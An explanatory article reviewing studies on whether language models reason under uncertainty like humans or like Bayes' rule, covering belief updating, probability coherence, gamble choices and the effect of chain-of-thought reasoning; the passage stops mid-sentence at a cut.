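# Do language models reason under uncertainty like humans, and does chain-of-thought change how they decide?

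## What reasoning under uncertainty involves, and what it is measured against

Reasoning under uncertainty means forming beliefs and choosing actions when the evidence does not settle what is true. Doctors do it when they interpret a test that is sometimes wrong, as do juries when they weigh eyewitness testimony. Psychologists have studied how well people do this since the 1960s, usually by giving them small problems whose correct answer follows from probability theory. Researchers now give the same kind of problem to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn from large collections of text and write their answers one fragment (a "token") at a time.

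Recent experiments test whether language models decide under uncertainty the way people do, and what changes when a model writes at length before it answers. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) examines both questions together. Neither question means much until we define what deciding consists of and what would count as doing it well.

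### Three steps, worked through

An agent with incomplete evidence has to decide what to observe next (evidence gathering), form a belief from what it has observed (inference), and choose an action based on that belief and its goal (choice). It can do one of these well and another badly.

Two urns contain only red and blue balls. In urn A 70% are red, and in urn B 30% are red. Someone picks an urn out of sight and draws four balls from it, putting each one back before the next draw. Three are red and one is blue. How likely is it that the urn is A?

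The answer depends on how likely A was before any ball came out, which is the prior probability. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the evidence, and it is simplest when written in odds:

$$\frac{P(A\mid S)}{P(B\mid S)}=\frac{P(S\mid A)}{P(S\mid B)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

$S$ stands for the balls drawn. The left side gives the posterior, the probability of A given those draws. The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the draws would be under each urn. Every red ball multiplies the odds on A by 7/3 and every blue ball by 3/7, so the blue ball cancels one of the reds and the ratio is (7/3)², or about 5.4. If both urns were equally likely at the start, the posterior for A is about 0.84. If A had one chance in five, the starting odds are 1 to 4, the final odds are about 1.36, and the posterior is about 0.58.

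The best choice also depends on the consequences of each mistake. Suppose acting on A when the urn is B is three times as bad as acting on B when the urn is A. If the posterior probability of A is $p$, acting on A has an expected loss of $3(1-p)$ and acting on B has an expected loss of $p$, so one should act on A only if $p$ is above 0.75. After the same four balls, one should therefore act on A under the first prior, where $p$ is 0.84, and on B under the second, where $p$ is 0.58, even though A is the likelier urn both times.

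Offering a fifth ball adds a decision about whether to gather more evidence. With equal priors, a blue ball would lower the posterior to 0.70 and change the action, while a red one would only confirm it. On average, seeing the ball reduces the expected loss by about 0.07, where the less serious mistake counts as a loss of 1. With the prior of one fifth, the reduction is only about 0.02, because a red ball would raise the posterior just past the threshold, to 0.76. If drawing the ball itself adds a loss of 0.05, it is therefore worth drawing with equal priors but not with the prior of one fifth.

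A score for correct answers hides most of this. When the prior is one fifth, an agent that ignores the prior arrives at 0.84 and wrongly acts on A. An agent that correctly works out 0.58 but ignores the costs also acts on A. Both are marked wrong, although the first failed at inference and the second at choice. Errors can also cancel. With equal priors, an agent that underweights the evidence and arrives at 0.70 should act on B, given that belief and the costs. If it also ignores the costs, it acts on A and is marked correct.

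If the experimenter counts how often the agent names the urn actually used, the score also depends on luck. In the button-pressing game that Guiomar and colleagues built, even the best possible player finds the target in only 67.8% of games. Counting agreement with Bayes' rule removes the luck, but Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025), in *Who is More Bayesian*, object that an error on a near toss-up then counts as much as an error on an obvious case. They prefer a ratio they call efficiency, which is the agent's expected chance of picking the right urn divided by a perfect Bayesian's. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measure the shortfall as regret, the extra expected loss from the action taken, and separate the part due to belief from the part due to action.

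### The Bayesian benchmark and the human one

All of these measures use the Bayesian benchmark, the answer or action that follows from Bayes' rule and the stated goal. The human benchmark is what people do on the same task, including their regular errors. The two can differ widely. *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018), a review of half a century of experiments, describes a problem from the psychologist Ward Edwards with the same 70/30 urns, equal priors and twelve draws, eight red and four blue. Most people answer 70% or 80%, but the correct posterior is 97%.

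So a model that moves from 60% to 75% on this problem becomes both more accurate and more like people, but if it then reaches 97%, it becomes less like people even though its accuracy has improved again. The claim that reasoning makes models more human is therefore different from the claim that it makes them better, and an experiment that reports only one benchmark can't distinguish between them.

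Edwards called the human pattern conservatism. People, according to Edwards (2013), in *Conservatism in human information processing* (a text from the 1960s, dated here by its online edition), change their opinions in an orderly way, usually in proportion to what Bayes' rule prescribes. They just don't go far enough. To measure how far, Benjamin uses a version of the rule that goes back to the economist David Grether:

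$$\frac{\pi(A\mid S)}{\pi(B\mid S)}=\left[\frac{P(S\mid A)}{P(S\mid B)}\right]^{c}\left[\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\right]^{d}$$

The $\pi$ on the left is the person's own probability. The exponent $c$ is the weight on the evidence and $d$ is the weight on the prior. For a Bayesian, both equal 1. Benjamin pools experiments with equal priors and estimates $c$ at 0.20, or 0.38 where the experimenters paid participants for accuracy. In his summary, people err far more often by underusing evidence than by overusing it.

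The value of $c$ varies a good deal, though. After a single draw the mean is 0.70, or 0.86 with payment, and it tends to fall as evidence accumulates. After four draws it is 0.52, which would put a typical person at about 0.71 in the equal-prior urn example, below the 0.75 threshold. The decline seems to be partly because people attend to the proportion of red balls, although the strength of the evidence in these symmetric problems depends on how many more reds there are than blues. Three reds and a blue, for example, are exactly as informative as 51 reds and 49 blues. In a 1972 study that Benjamin describes, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky kept the proportion at two to one and increased the number of cards drawn from 6 to 12 to 60. The correct posterior rose from 80% to 94% to nearly 100%, but the median answers were 68%, 70% and 70%. In later experiments, people were somewhat more sensitive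 to the amount of evidence.

Why people stop short is less settled. They may misjudge how probable various draws are, or they may judge this correctly but give it too little weight. They may also dislike giving a number close to certainty, which would affect what they report more than what they infer. Benjamin finds some evidence for each explanation.

The other classic error is giving the prior too little weight. In 1973 Kahneman and Tversky gave people a sketch of a man called Jack, who likes carpentry and mathematical puzzles, and asked how likely he was to be an engineer. One group was told that the sketch came from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the other that the proportions were reversed. However strong or weak the sketch is as evidence, Bayes' rule requires the second group's odds to be about 5.4 times the first group's. Across this sketch and four similar ones, the mean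 answers were 50% and 55%, so the second group's odds were only 1.2 times the first's. When people were told nothing about the person, they correctly gave the base rate.

People also neglect the base rate when they are given all the numbers they need. In the cab problem, 15% of a city's cabs are Green, and a witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time says that the cab in an accident was Green. The probability that the cab was Green is 41%. When the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel gave the problem to high-school graduates, about a tenth gave an answer near 41%, while 36% answered 80%, which is the witness's accuracy and ignores the base rate. Far fewer people make this mistake if the problem says that 85% of the city's cab accidents involve Blue cabs, which makes the base rate seem causally relevant.

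Grether distrusted verbal sketches because, as Mu and colleagues report, they bring in information that the experimenter can't control. His 1980 experiment instead used draws from containers with known contents, with priors of one third, one half or two thirds, and paid some participants for correct guesses. People gave the evidence especially heavy weight when the proportion drawn exactly matched one of the containers, which fits Kahneman and Tversky's idea that people judge by resemblance. His repetitions in 1992 gave much less clear results, and Benjamin's pooled data show almost no such effect but are too noisy to rule one out.

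The evidence for base-rate neglect itself is stronger. Benjamin estimates $d$ at 0.60 overall and 0.43 in the experiments that paid for accuracy, so there is no sign that payment corrects it, though this compares different experiments rather than the same one with and without pay. Total neglect is less common than the cab problem suggests. Of the seven urn-type experiments he lists that varied the prior, five found that people used it too little and two found that they used it too much.

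In Benjamin's terms, a person can show both conservatism and base-rate neglect, since $c$ and $d$ can each be below 1. Mu and colleagues instead define the two as opposites, with conservatism as too much weight on the prior relative to the evidence and base-rate neglect as the reverse. A person with both biases can end up less confident in a hypothesis than the prior warrants, even after seeing evidence for it. In one experiment by Dale Griffin and Tversky, urn A had a 90% prior and 60% red balls, against 40% in urn B. Participants saw six reds in ten draws, which favours A. The median participant then gave A a 70% probability, compared with 95% under Bayes' rule.

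Benjamin names three situations in which people update too much: when the two urns have similar contents, when new evidence agrees with what the person already believes, and when it contradicts an extreme prior. Otherwise people mostly update too little. Because the direction of the human error depends on the problem, a researcher testing whether a model errs "like a human" has to specify the kind of problem.

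Another pattern, probability matching, appears in people's choices rather than their beliefs. If a light turns red at random on 70% of rounds, the best policy is to guess red every time and be right on 70% of them. A person who matches probabilities guesses red on only 70% of rounds and is right on 58%. They can do this even if their belief about the light is perfect. Benjamin's estimates of $c$ and $d$ come from experiments on belief, so they don't measure how common or strong this habit is.

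How poorly people perform depends heavily on what they are asked to do. Mu and colleagues reanalysed older experiments in which some participants picked an urn and others reported a probability, and in both designs people reached more than 96% of the efficiency of a perfect Bayesian. This is consistent with a $c$ of 0.20 because, when the priors are equal and both errors are equally serious, a person who badly underuses the evidence still ends up on the correct side of 50% and so picks the correct urn. Such conservatism still makes reported probabilities badly wrong, and it can lead to the wrong choice when one error is more serious than the other.

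The human benchmark is also an average over people who differ a lot. The most efficient group in the reanalysis was nearly Bayesian, while a significant share of participants leaned too far towards the prior or towards the evidence. The other standard is also disputed. The review chapter *Judgment and Decision Making* notes that researchers often disagree about what the correct benchmark is in a given situation. Urn problems avoid much of that dispute because they provide all the information the calculation needs, but they resemble few decisions people make outside a laboratory.

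### Finding out what a model believes

Inference produces a belief, which nobody can observe directly in a person or a model. Experimenters have three ways to measure it.

Researchers can ask a model to report a probability. Sun and colleagues do this with a quadratic scoring rule, which sets a penalty equal to the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, so an agent that wants the smallest expected penalty should report what it believes. Even so, they do not assume that the reported belief is the model's "true" one. Evidence from people supports this caution, because the probabilities they report can depend on which options they are shown. In a study that Benjamin cites, business students gave the Wharton school a median 30% chance of topping a ranking when it was one of six options, and 60% when the only two options were Wharton and any other school.

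Researchers can also run the model many times on the same problem and count how often it gives each answer. Models usually pick each token partly at random, so answers vary between runs. But the count is easy to misread. Suppose a model answers "A" in 84% of runs on the equal-prior urn problem. It could have the correct posterior and choose each urn with that probability, or it could have some other belief and a noisy way of acting on it. A perfect Bayesian asked to pick the more likely urn would answer "A" every time.

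Researchers can also infer the belief from choices. If an agent acts on A when the threshold is 0.6 but switches to B when the costs raise it to 0.7, its probability for A is presumably between 0.6 and 0.7. Sun and colleagues ask for decisions at nine thresholds per problem and infer a belief only when the answers switch exactly once. The agent doesn't have to state a probability, but the method assumes that it uses the costs correctly, which is often in doubt.

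### Chain of thought, and whether it reports anything

A chain of thought is the text that a model writes before its answer. On the urn problem, the model might list the priors, multiply the likelihoods and compare the result with the threshold. Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long chain of thought. Many have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much they write before answering.

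Guiomar and colleagues compare base models that must answer in a single token, models that write a chain of thought of up to 500 tokens, and reasoning models at low and high effort. Comparing a reasoning model at two effort levels isolates the effect of writing better than comparing it with a base model, because the trained model stays the same and mainly the amount it writes changes. Reasoning models and base models also differ in training, and often in size and developer, so a difference between them can't be attributed to the writing alone.

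Suppose that in the urn problem with the prior of one fifth, a model acts on A without a chain of thought and correctly acts on B with one. If this happens reliably, writing the chain of thought changed the answer. Faithfulness is a separate matter, and means the degree to which a chain of thought describes what actually produced the answer. If the prompt also contained the remark "I'm fairly sure it's B" and the remark swayed the model, a chain of thought that presents only a calculation is unfaithful, though writing it may still have helped. A chain of thought can also be faithful without changing the answer, as when a model would act on B either way and the text accurately describes the considerations behind that choice.

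Researchers differ on how much to trust a model's written reasoning. Mu and colleagues treat the steps as a window into the model's "thought process" and use them to locate its mistakes. Guiomar and colleagues, citing earlier tests, warn that the steps can differ from the processes inside the model. When an arithmetic mistake in the steps also appears in the final number, the model very probably used the steps to reach its answer. A flawless derivation with the right answer is weaker evidence that it did, because the model might have given that answer anyway.

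## Stated probabilities compared with Bayes' rule and with people

Asking a model only for a probability tests inference alone, because the model doesn't have to choose what to observe or weigh the consequences of a mistake. If researchers can calculate the posterior, they can compare the model's answer with it. For most everyday questions they can't, so they can only compare the model's answers with people's.

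### Everyday inferences

In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) gave people and reasoning models 210 questions such as "There was an accident on the highway. How likely is it that traffic was worse than usual?" They built the set, ProbCOPA, from COPA, an older test that describes a situation and asks which of two possible causes or effects is more plausible. They took 105 COPA items about effects and split each into two questions, one for each possible effect. For example, they paired "A drought occurred in the region" once with "The crops perished" and once with "The water became contaminated", and respondents rated each pairing separately.

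The human ratings came from 328 native English speakers, who each rated up to 30 items on a slider from 0 to 100. A guide beside the slider matched ranges to phrases. For example, 66 to 84 meant "likely". Each item received ratings from 25 to 30 people. When 30 new participants rated 30 of the items, their average ratings correlated at 0.98 with the original ones, so the human benchmark is stable.

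People used the whole scale. Their ratings of each item formed one cluster rather than two, which suggests that they understood the item in the same way and differed only on how likely it was. They agreed most about items near the ends of the scale and did not closely agree that any item was of medium likelihood.

The eight models were GPT-5, Gemini 3, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3, Kimi K2, GLM-4.6, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Each answered every item 30 times, reasoning first and then giving a number, with the same guide to the scale. Kamath and colleagues compared these answers with the human ratings on two measures. Differential entropy measures how spread out a set of ratings is:

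$$h(X)=-\int f(x)\log f(x)\,dx$$

The function $f$ is the density of the ratings. Ratings spread evenly over a range of width $w$ have an entropy of $\log w$, which is about 3.0 for a range of 20 points, 0.7 for a range of two, and negative for a range narrower than one point. Kamath and colleagues prefer entropy to variance because ratings clustered at both ends of the scale have a large variance even if each cluster is narrow.

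Wasserstein distance measures how far apart two sets of ratings are:

$$W_1(P,Q)=\inf_{J}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim J}\,|x-y|$$

$J$ is a way of pairing the ratings in one set with those in the other, and the distance is the smallest average gap that any pairing gives. Suppose people's ratings are spread evenly from 40 to 60. A model that always answers 70 is 20 points away. A model that always answers 50 matches the typical human rating but is still 5 points away because its answers never vary. A large distance can therefore come from a different typical answer, too little variation, or both.

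The models differed from people in both ways. They rarely gave ratings in the middle of the scale. Even GPT-5, which avoided the middle least, seldom answered near 50. The models' median answers were close to people's on items that people considered very likely or very unlikely, but not on the items in between. The new human participants did come close on those middle items. Kamath and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that models are overconfident, which goes a little further than these data support. The models' answers are more extreme than people's, but they may not be worse, because nobody knows the correct probability that an unspecified accident slowed the traffic.

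Even more consistently, the models' answers varied less than people's. Gemini 3's answers had lower entropy than people's on all 210 items, and the other models' answers almost never varied more than people's. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, didn't fix this, because models often began to produce endless random text before their answers varied as much as people's. Asking a model to answer as a character, such as a 23-year-old barista in Ottawa, had little effect. Pooling all the models' answers brought them closer to the human ratings, but the answers of a second group of people were closer.

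Kamath and colleagues also compared low with high reasoning effort on 30 items and found no significant difference in the median answer for any item or model. On these questions, extra reasoning made the models' typical answers neither more nor less like people's. They contrast this result with an earlier study by Mei and colleagues, in which more reasoning made models more overconfident. However, the comparison was between shorter and longer written reasoning, and the main experiment had no condition without a chain of thought.

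In the researchers' trials of Claude Opus 4.6, the model apparently answered without a chain of thought at low and medium effort, which they hadn't intended. It produced exactly ten tokens per answer and typically gave the same number in all 30 runs. The researchers suspect that the model, or the system around it, classified the questions as too easy to need reasoning. They couldn't confirm this, so they left the model out of their main analysis, and its uniform answers can't be attributed to the missing chain of thought.

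The length of the chains of thought was more informative, as models tended to write more about items that people disagreed about. The correlation between chain length and the entropy of the human ratings was 0.50 for Gemini 3, between 0.27 and 0.36 for DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2, GPT-5 and Qwen3, and under 0.20 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-4.6. Chain length was more weakly correlated with how long people took to answer, at 0.18 for Gemini 3 and at most 0.25, for Qwen3. Some of this weakness is expected, because people's own disagreement and response times correlate at only 0.31. Still, these correlations are little evidence that a long chain of thought corresponds to human mental effort.

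Kamath and colleagues then read 100 of the chains and found that 90 included alternative scenarios before giving a number. When Kimi K2 was asked whether the owner of a bike with a flat tyre pumped it up, its chain listed replacing the tube and taking the bike to a shop as other possibilities. One might expect considering alternatives to lead to moderate answers, which makes the scarcity of middle ratings more surprising. Kamath and colleagues caution that the chains may not be faithful, so the listed alternatives may have had little effect on the number.

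### Updating on evidence in the prompt

Coin flips do have a known posterior. If every possible bias of a coin is equally likely at the start and $k$ of the first $n$ flips are heads, Bayes' rule gives a probability of $(k+1)/(n+2)$ that the next flip is heads. After three heads in four flips, this probability is 0.67.

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, compared small open models with Bayes' rule. They measured the probability that each model assigned to "heads" and to "tails" as its next words, rather than asking it to state a number, so there was no room for a chain of thought. Before seeing any flips, every model favoured heads. Telling a model how biased the coin was made little difference. Models without instruction training still gave heads roughly 60% to 80%, regardless of the bias they were told. Instruction-trained models did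 somewhat better, mostly when the stated bias was 0% or 100%. Showing the models actual flips worked better. Three flips helped a good deal, though even 100 didn't close the gap completely.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models update roughly as they should and that most of the error comes from bad priors. But another of their experiments makes that conclusion hard to accept without reservation.

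 They showed the models 100 flips of a coin that came up heads 75% of the time for the first 50 flips and 25% of the time afterwards. Ordinary Bayesian updating didn't reproduce the models' predictions, so they added a forgetting factor, $\gamma$:

$$\alpha\leftarrow\gamma\alpha+I(H),\qquad \beta\leftarrow\gamma\beta+I(T)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are running counts of heads and tails, $I(H)$ is 1 if the latest flip was heads and 0 otherwise, and $I(T)$ is defined the same way for tails. The predicted probability of heads is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. When $\gamma=1$, earlier flips keep their full weight. The best-fitting values of $\gamma$ ranged from 0.31 for the instruction-trained Gemma 2 2B to 0.91 for the instruction-trained Mistral 7B.

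Gupta and colleagues call this a "slight" discount, which is fair for Mistral, whose predictions rest on the equivalent of about 11 flips. Gemma's rest on the equivalent of 1.4 flips, and the latest flip alone carries 69% of the weight. In four of the eight models $\gamma$ is below 0.5, so the latest flip outweighs all the earlier ones combined. Discounting older flips is sensible if the coin may have changed, as it had in this experiment. With a fixed coin, it discards most of the evidence, which is a fault in the updating rather than in the prior.

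Forgetting also makes the order of the flips matter, which shouldn't happen if the coin's probability of heads stays the same. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) had examined a related requirement, the martingale property. A Bayesian's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities it will hold after the next observation, weighted by how likely each observation is. After one head, for example, the probability of another is 2/3. It will rise to 3/4 if the next flip is heads and fall to 1/2 if it is tails, so the weighted average is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. If the average were higher or lower than the current probability, the current probability should already have been raised or lowered to match. According to *Everything Is Prediction*, an overview of machine learning as Bayesian inference, language models pass such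 tests only partially, and the order of the examples in a prompt affects their predictions.

Larger and smaller models tend to deviate from the posterior in different directions. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) showed 100 coin flips, one per conversational turn, to seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The larger models distinguished more clearly between coins with different biases, but their predictions often went too far towards 0 or 1, while the smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 50%. The smaller models' predictions also changed visibly when all the flips arrived in a single message, so some of their error comes from the format.

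The overshooting could at least partly reflect good choices rather than exaggerated beliefs. Samanta and colleagues asked each model to "Predict the next flip" and treated the probability it gave to "heads" as its belief. As in the urn problem, a model that believes heads has a 0.75 probability and simply picks the likelier option would give "heads" a probability close to 1. This study, too, measured the answers without a chain of thought.

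Reasoning models that state a probability can do much better on simple problems. Sun and colleagues showed models a table of past cases and asked for the probability of an outcome in a new case. With reasoning on, several frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave exactly the right probability when the cases had one feature or none. Errors appeared with three features and grew with five. Ambiguity in the problem may explain some of these errors. The models had to work out how the features combined, and their losses shrank when Sun and colleagues scored the same data by a different rule.

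Sun and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 with and without reasoning, but the clearest difference was in its actions. Whether reported beliefs guide actions is a separate question. The difference between these exact answers and the coin-flip results can't be attributed to chain of thought either, because the models and tasks also differed.

Language models depart from Bayes' rule in another way when the evidence is given in words. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) divided transcripts of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey into separate pieces of evidence. A model played the court and received the evidence in three instalments, with the evidence most favourable to conviction first in one version and last in the other. By the end, the court had seen the same evidence in both versions, so a Bayesian would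 reach the same verdict.

The models convicted significantly more often when the strongest prosecution evidence came first. Both small models and GPT-5 did this, even when the prompt told them to follow Bayes' rule. Cheng and colleagues compare this to motivated updating in people, who may discount later evidence that conflicts with a view they have formed. These models gave too much weight to the earliest testimony, whereas the models Gupta and colleagues tested gave too much to the latest coin flips. The two order effects are nearly opposite, and neither result establishes that models share a general human bias. Conviction rates also measure choices rather than probabilities, but Cheng and colleagues asked for probabilities as well. In trials whose pieces of evidence were roughly independent, the larger models' probabilities correlated moderately with the calculated posteriors, and the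 smaller models' correlated less.

### Probabilities that contradict one another

Judgments can break the rules of probability even when nobody knows the correct answer. If $A$ is rain and $B$ is cold, then whatever the weather is like,

$$P(A)+P(B)-P(A\text{ and }B)-P(A\text{ or }B)=0$$

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models on eight such identities. They used 24 pairs of events, half about English weather and half about politics and society, and asked for each probability separately. They told the models to answer with only a number, so there was no chain of thought.

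The results followed a pattern already known from people. The identity above adds two probabilities and subtracts two, and totals for such balanced identities are near zero on average. Totals are above zero for identities with one more positive term than negative, such as $P(A)+P(B\text{ and not }A)-P(A\text{ or }B)$. With two extra positive terms, people's totals are about twice as large as with one.

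A pull towards the middle of the scale would produce this pattern. In the Bayesian Sampler, a theory of human judgment that Zhu and Griffiths favour, a person imagines $N$ instances of an event and combines them with a prior centred on one half. If $\theta$ is the underlying probability and $b$ is the strength of the prior, the average answer is

$$\frac{N}{N+2b}\,\theta+\frac{b}{N+2b}$$

With $N=8$ and $b=1$ this is $0.8\theta+0.1$, so an underlying 0.9 becomes 0.82 and an underlying 0.1 becomes 0.18. The constant 0.1 in each answer cancels when an identity has equally many positive and negative terms, but one extra positive term leaves 0.1 and two leave 0.2.

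The theory also predicts that repeated answers vary most when their average is near one half, and Zhu and Griffiths found this pattern when they asked each question five times. But a rival theory attributes the same errors to random noise, and the models' answers don't show which theory is right. Zhu and Griffiths also note that someone who gave the same probability to every question would deviate from the identities in a similar way. The models do resemble people, but the resemblance could have several causes. Larger models were closer to coherent, though none was fully coherent.

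Neither Kamath and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues tested the identities, so it is unknown whether newer models still fail in this way. The pattern may have changed, because the models in ProbCOPA avoided the middle of the scale, whereas the 2024 explanation depends on a pull towards it. If a model's answers shift towards the extremes instead, the unbalanced identities would tend to deviate from zero in the opposite direction. The answers would still be incoherent, but no longer in the way people's are. However, the two studies asked different questions in different formats, so only a direct test could settle this.

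### Training a model to update

Qiu and colleagues (2025) tried to teach models to reason probabilistically in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Two of them, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026), give a shorter account of the experiment in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user and then learns which one the user wanted. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and cost. The user's preferences stay fixed but hidden, so every choice is evidence about them. Because the model gives a recommendation rather than a probability, the experiment measures inference less directly than the other studies do.

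The standard of comparison was a program called the Bayesian Assistant, which keeps a probability for each possible set of preferences and updates these by Bayes' rule after every round. It reached 81% accuracy by the last round. Language models without special training did considerably worse, and many stopped improving after a single round. Human participants improved more than most models did but also fell short of the Bayesian Assistant.

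Qiu and colleagues then trained models on example recommendations from one of two assistants. In "oracle teaching", the assistant knew the user's preferences and was always right. In "Bayesian teaching", it was the Bayesian Assistant, which often guessed wrong in the early rounds. Both helped, but Bayesian teaching consistently helped more. Van Steenkiste and Linzen had expected this, because an oracle's first answer depends on knowledge the model doesn't have, while the Bayesian Assistant's guess follows from evidence the model can also see. After Bayesian teaching, models made the same recommendation as the Bayesian Assistant about 80% of the time. Models trained only on flights also improved at recommending hotels and products in a web shop.

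A model can make the same recommendations as a Bayesian without forming the same beliefs. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, checked for this in the models that Qiu and colleagues had trained, mainly versions of Gemma 2 9B. They read each recommendation from the probabilities of the tokens "1", "2" and "3", again with no chain of thought. The Bayes-trained model agreed with the Bayesian Assistant 84% of the time, the oracle-trained model 69%, and the original model about a third of the time, as expected from guessing.

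When the Bayes-trained model was wrong, it gave an average probability of 52% to the Bayesian Assistant's second choice and 17% to its last. The oracle-trained model's errors followed the Assistant's ranking less closely, with averages of 48% and 26%. The Bayes-trained model's uncertainty also correlated more strongly with the Assistant's (0.61, against 0.30 for the oracle-trained model).

Tsvilodub and colleagues then trained simple linear readouts, called probes, to recover the Bayesian Assistant's beliefs from the activity inside each model. The beliefs recovered from the Bayes-trained model were closer to the correct ones. Just before the last round, their divergence was 0.25, compared with 0.40 for the oracle-trained model, where zero is a perfect match. Transferring beliefs from the Bayes-trained model to the oracle-trained model made the oracle-trained model more Bayesian, though still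 less so than the Bayes-trained model. However, how accurately a probe recovered the belief in a given conversation did not predict how closely the model's recommendation probabilities followed the Bayesian ones. This is evidence against a simple account in which the model forms a belief and then acts on it.

Training can also move models away from Bayes' rule. Cheng and colleagues rewarded three small models for following several rules that describe human updating, including Grether's formula, which weights the prior and the evidence separately. On parameter values outside the training range, this reduced the gap between the models' reported beliefs and those the rules prescribed by 26.5% on average. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average gap fell from 0.237 to 0.175. What developers reward therefore partly determines how human or Bayesian a model's updating looks, and a result for one model may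 not hold for another.

### Repeated runs and different people

Kamath and colleagues found that models vary less than people by comparing 30 answers from a single model with one answer each from 25 to 30 people. People's answers differ because people have different experience of things such as traffic, droughts and flat tyres, whereas one model's answers differ by chance, by an amount that depends on the temperature setting. A narrow spread also doesn't mean that the model is certain. If a model answers 50 in every run, its answers don't vary, but each one expresses as much uncertainty as the scale allows.

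Under Zhu and Griffiths' standard, a judge who has learned nothing new should give the same probability when asked again. A model's answers in ProbCOPA vary less than those of a group of people, which would count as coherence in their test. Running one model 30 times is most like asking one person 30 times, and people do give different answers when asked twice. The ProbCOPA participants rated each item only once, so their ratings can't show how much of the human spread is disagreement between people and how much is inconsistency within each person.

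## Choices between gambles whose odds are given

A question such as "Would you rather have $45 for certain or a 50% chance of $100?" gives the probability, whereas the studies of belief asked for one. The answer therefore mostly shows how a person or a model uses the odds and payoffs to choose.

### Expected value and prospect theory

The expected value of a gamble is the average payoff one would get by taking it many times:

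$$EV=\sum_i p_i x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is a possible payoff and $p_i$ is its probability. The gamble above has an expected value of $50, more than the sure $45. But taking the $45 isn't necessarily a mistake, because someone who needs $40 for rent tonight has a good reason to avoid the gamble. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, allows for this by replacing each payoff with how useful it is to the person. Expected value is the right benchmark only for an agent that wants as much money as possible on average, and most of the studies below assume this goal without telling the model.

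Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, describes what people actually do. It measures outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what the person has now, and gives each a subjective value:

$$v(x)=\begin{cases}x^{\sigma} & x\ge 0\\ -\lambda(-x)^{\sigma} & x<0\end{cases}$$

It also replaces each probability with a decision weight:

$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

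When $\sigma$ is below 1, each extra dollar adds less value than the one before. When $\lambda$ is above 1, a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases, which psychologists call loss aversion. When $\gamma$ is below 1, people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little.

In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated $\sigma$ at 0.88 and $\gamma$ at 0.61 for gains. The sure $45 then has a value of 45^0.88, or about 28.5. The $100 has a value of 57.5 and the 50% chance has a weight of 0.42, so the gamble is worth about 24.2, less than the sure amount. The curved value function alone would not reverse the choice, because with a weight of 0.5 the gamble would be worth 28.8, slightly more than the sure amount.

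Suppose the choice is instead between losing $45 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $100. With the same parameters, both values are negative and $\lambda$ multiplies both, so the gamble is now less bad. Describing the same outcomes as losses rather than gains can therefore reverse a preference, which is called a framing effect.

### Reasoning models and conversational models

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave three pairs of gambles to 20 language models and 360 people in the United States.

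| Option A | Option B | Expected values |
|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | $33.00 and $32.64 |
| 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain | $4,000 and $3,500 |
| 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.70 and $0.80 |

Each pair also had a version with losses. The models answered every version ten times, with the options in both orders. Ge and colleagues then correlated how often each model chose an option with how often people chose it, and with the choices of a hypothetical agent that always maximises expected value.

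The models fell into two groups. The choices of three leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated with the imaginary agent's at 0.86 or higher. For four models that Ge and colleagues call conversational, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the correlation was below 0.5. People's choices correlated with the agent's at only 0.14, probably because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value. None of these seven models closely resembled people. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, at 0.42, and the reasoning models resembled people less than the conversational ones did.

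On other measures, however, people were more like the reasoning models. Swapping the order of the options or switching from gains to losses often changed a conversational model's answer. These changes affected people less and hardly affected the reasoning models. Many of the conversational models' departures from expected value were therefore not the errors people make.

Ge and colleagues attribute the split mainly to training in mathematical reasoning. Among the open models, for example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell in the conversational group, while its mathematical counterpart fell in the reasoning group. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing out reasoning.

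The same study also asked some models to explain their choices. Requesting a one-sentence explanation usually brought conversational models' choices closer to expected value, while requesting a mathematical explanation often undid part of that gain. The prompt asked for "A" or "B" plus an explanation, but Ge and colleagues didn't control which came first. If a model wrote the letter first, the explanation couldn't have affected its choice, though the request for one could have.

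Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, compared models with and without a chain of thought, which they call "thinking". They first tested whether the models' preferences were consistent enough to fit expected utility theory at all. This requires four properties:

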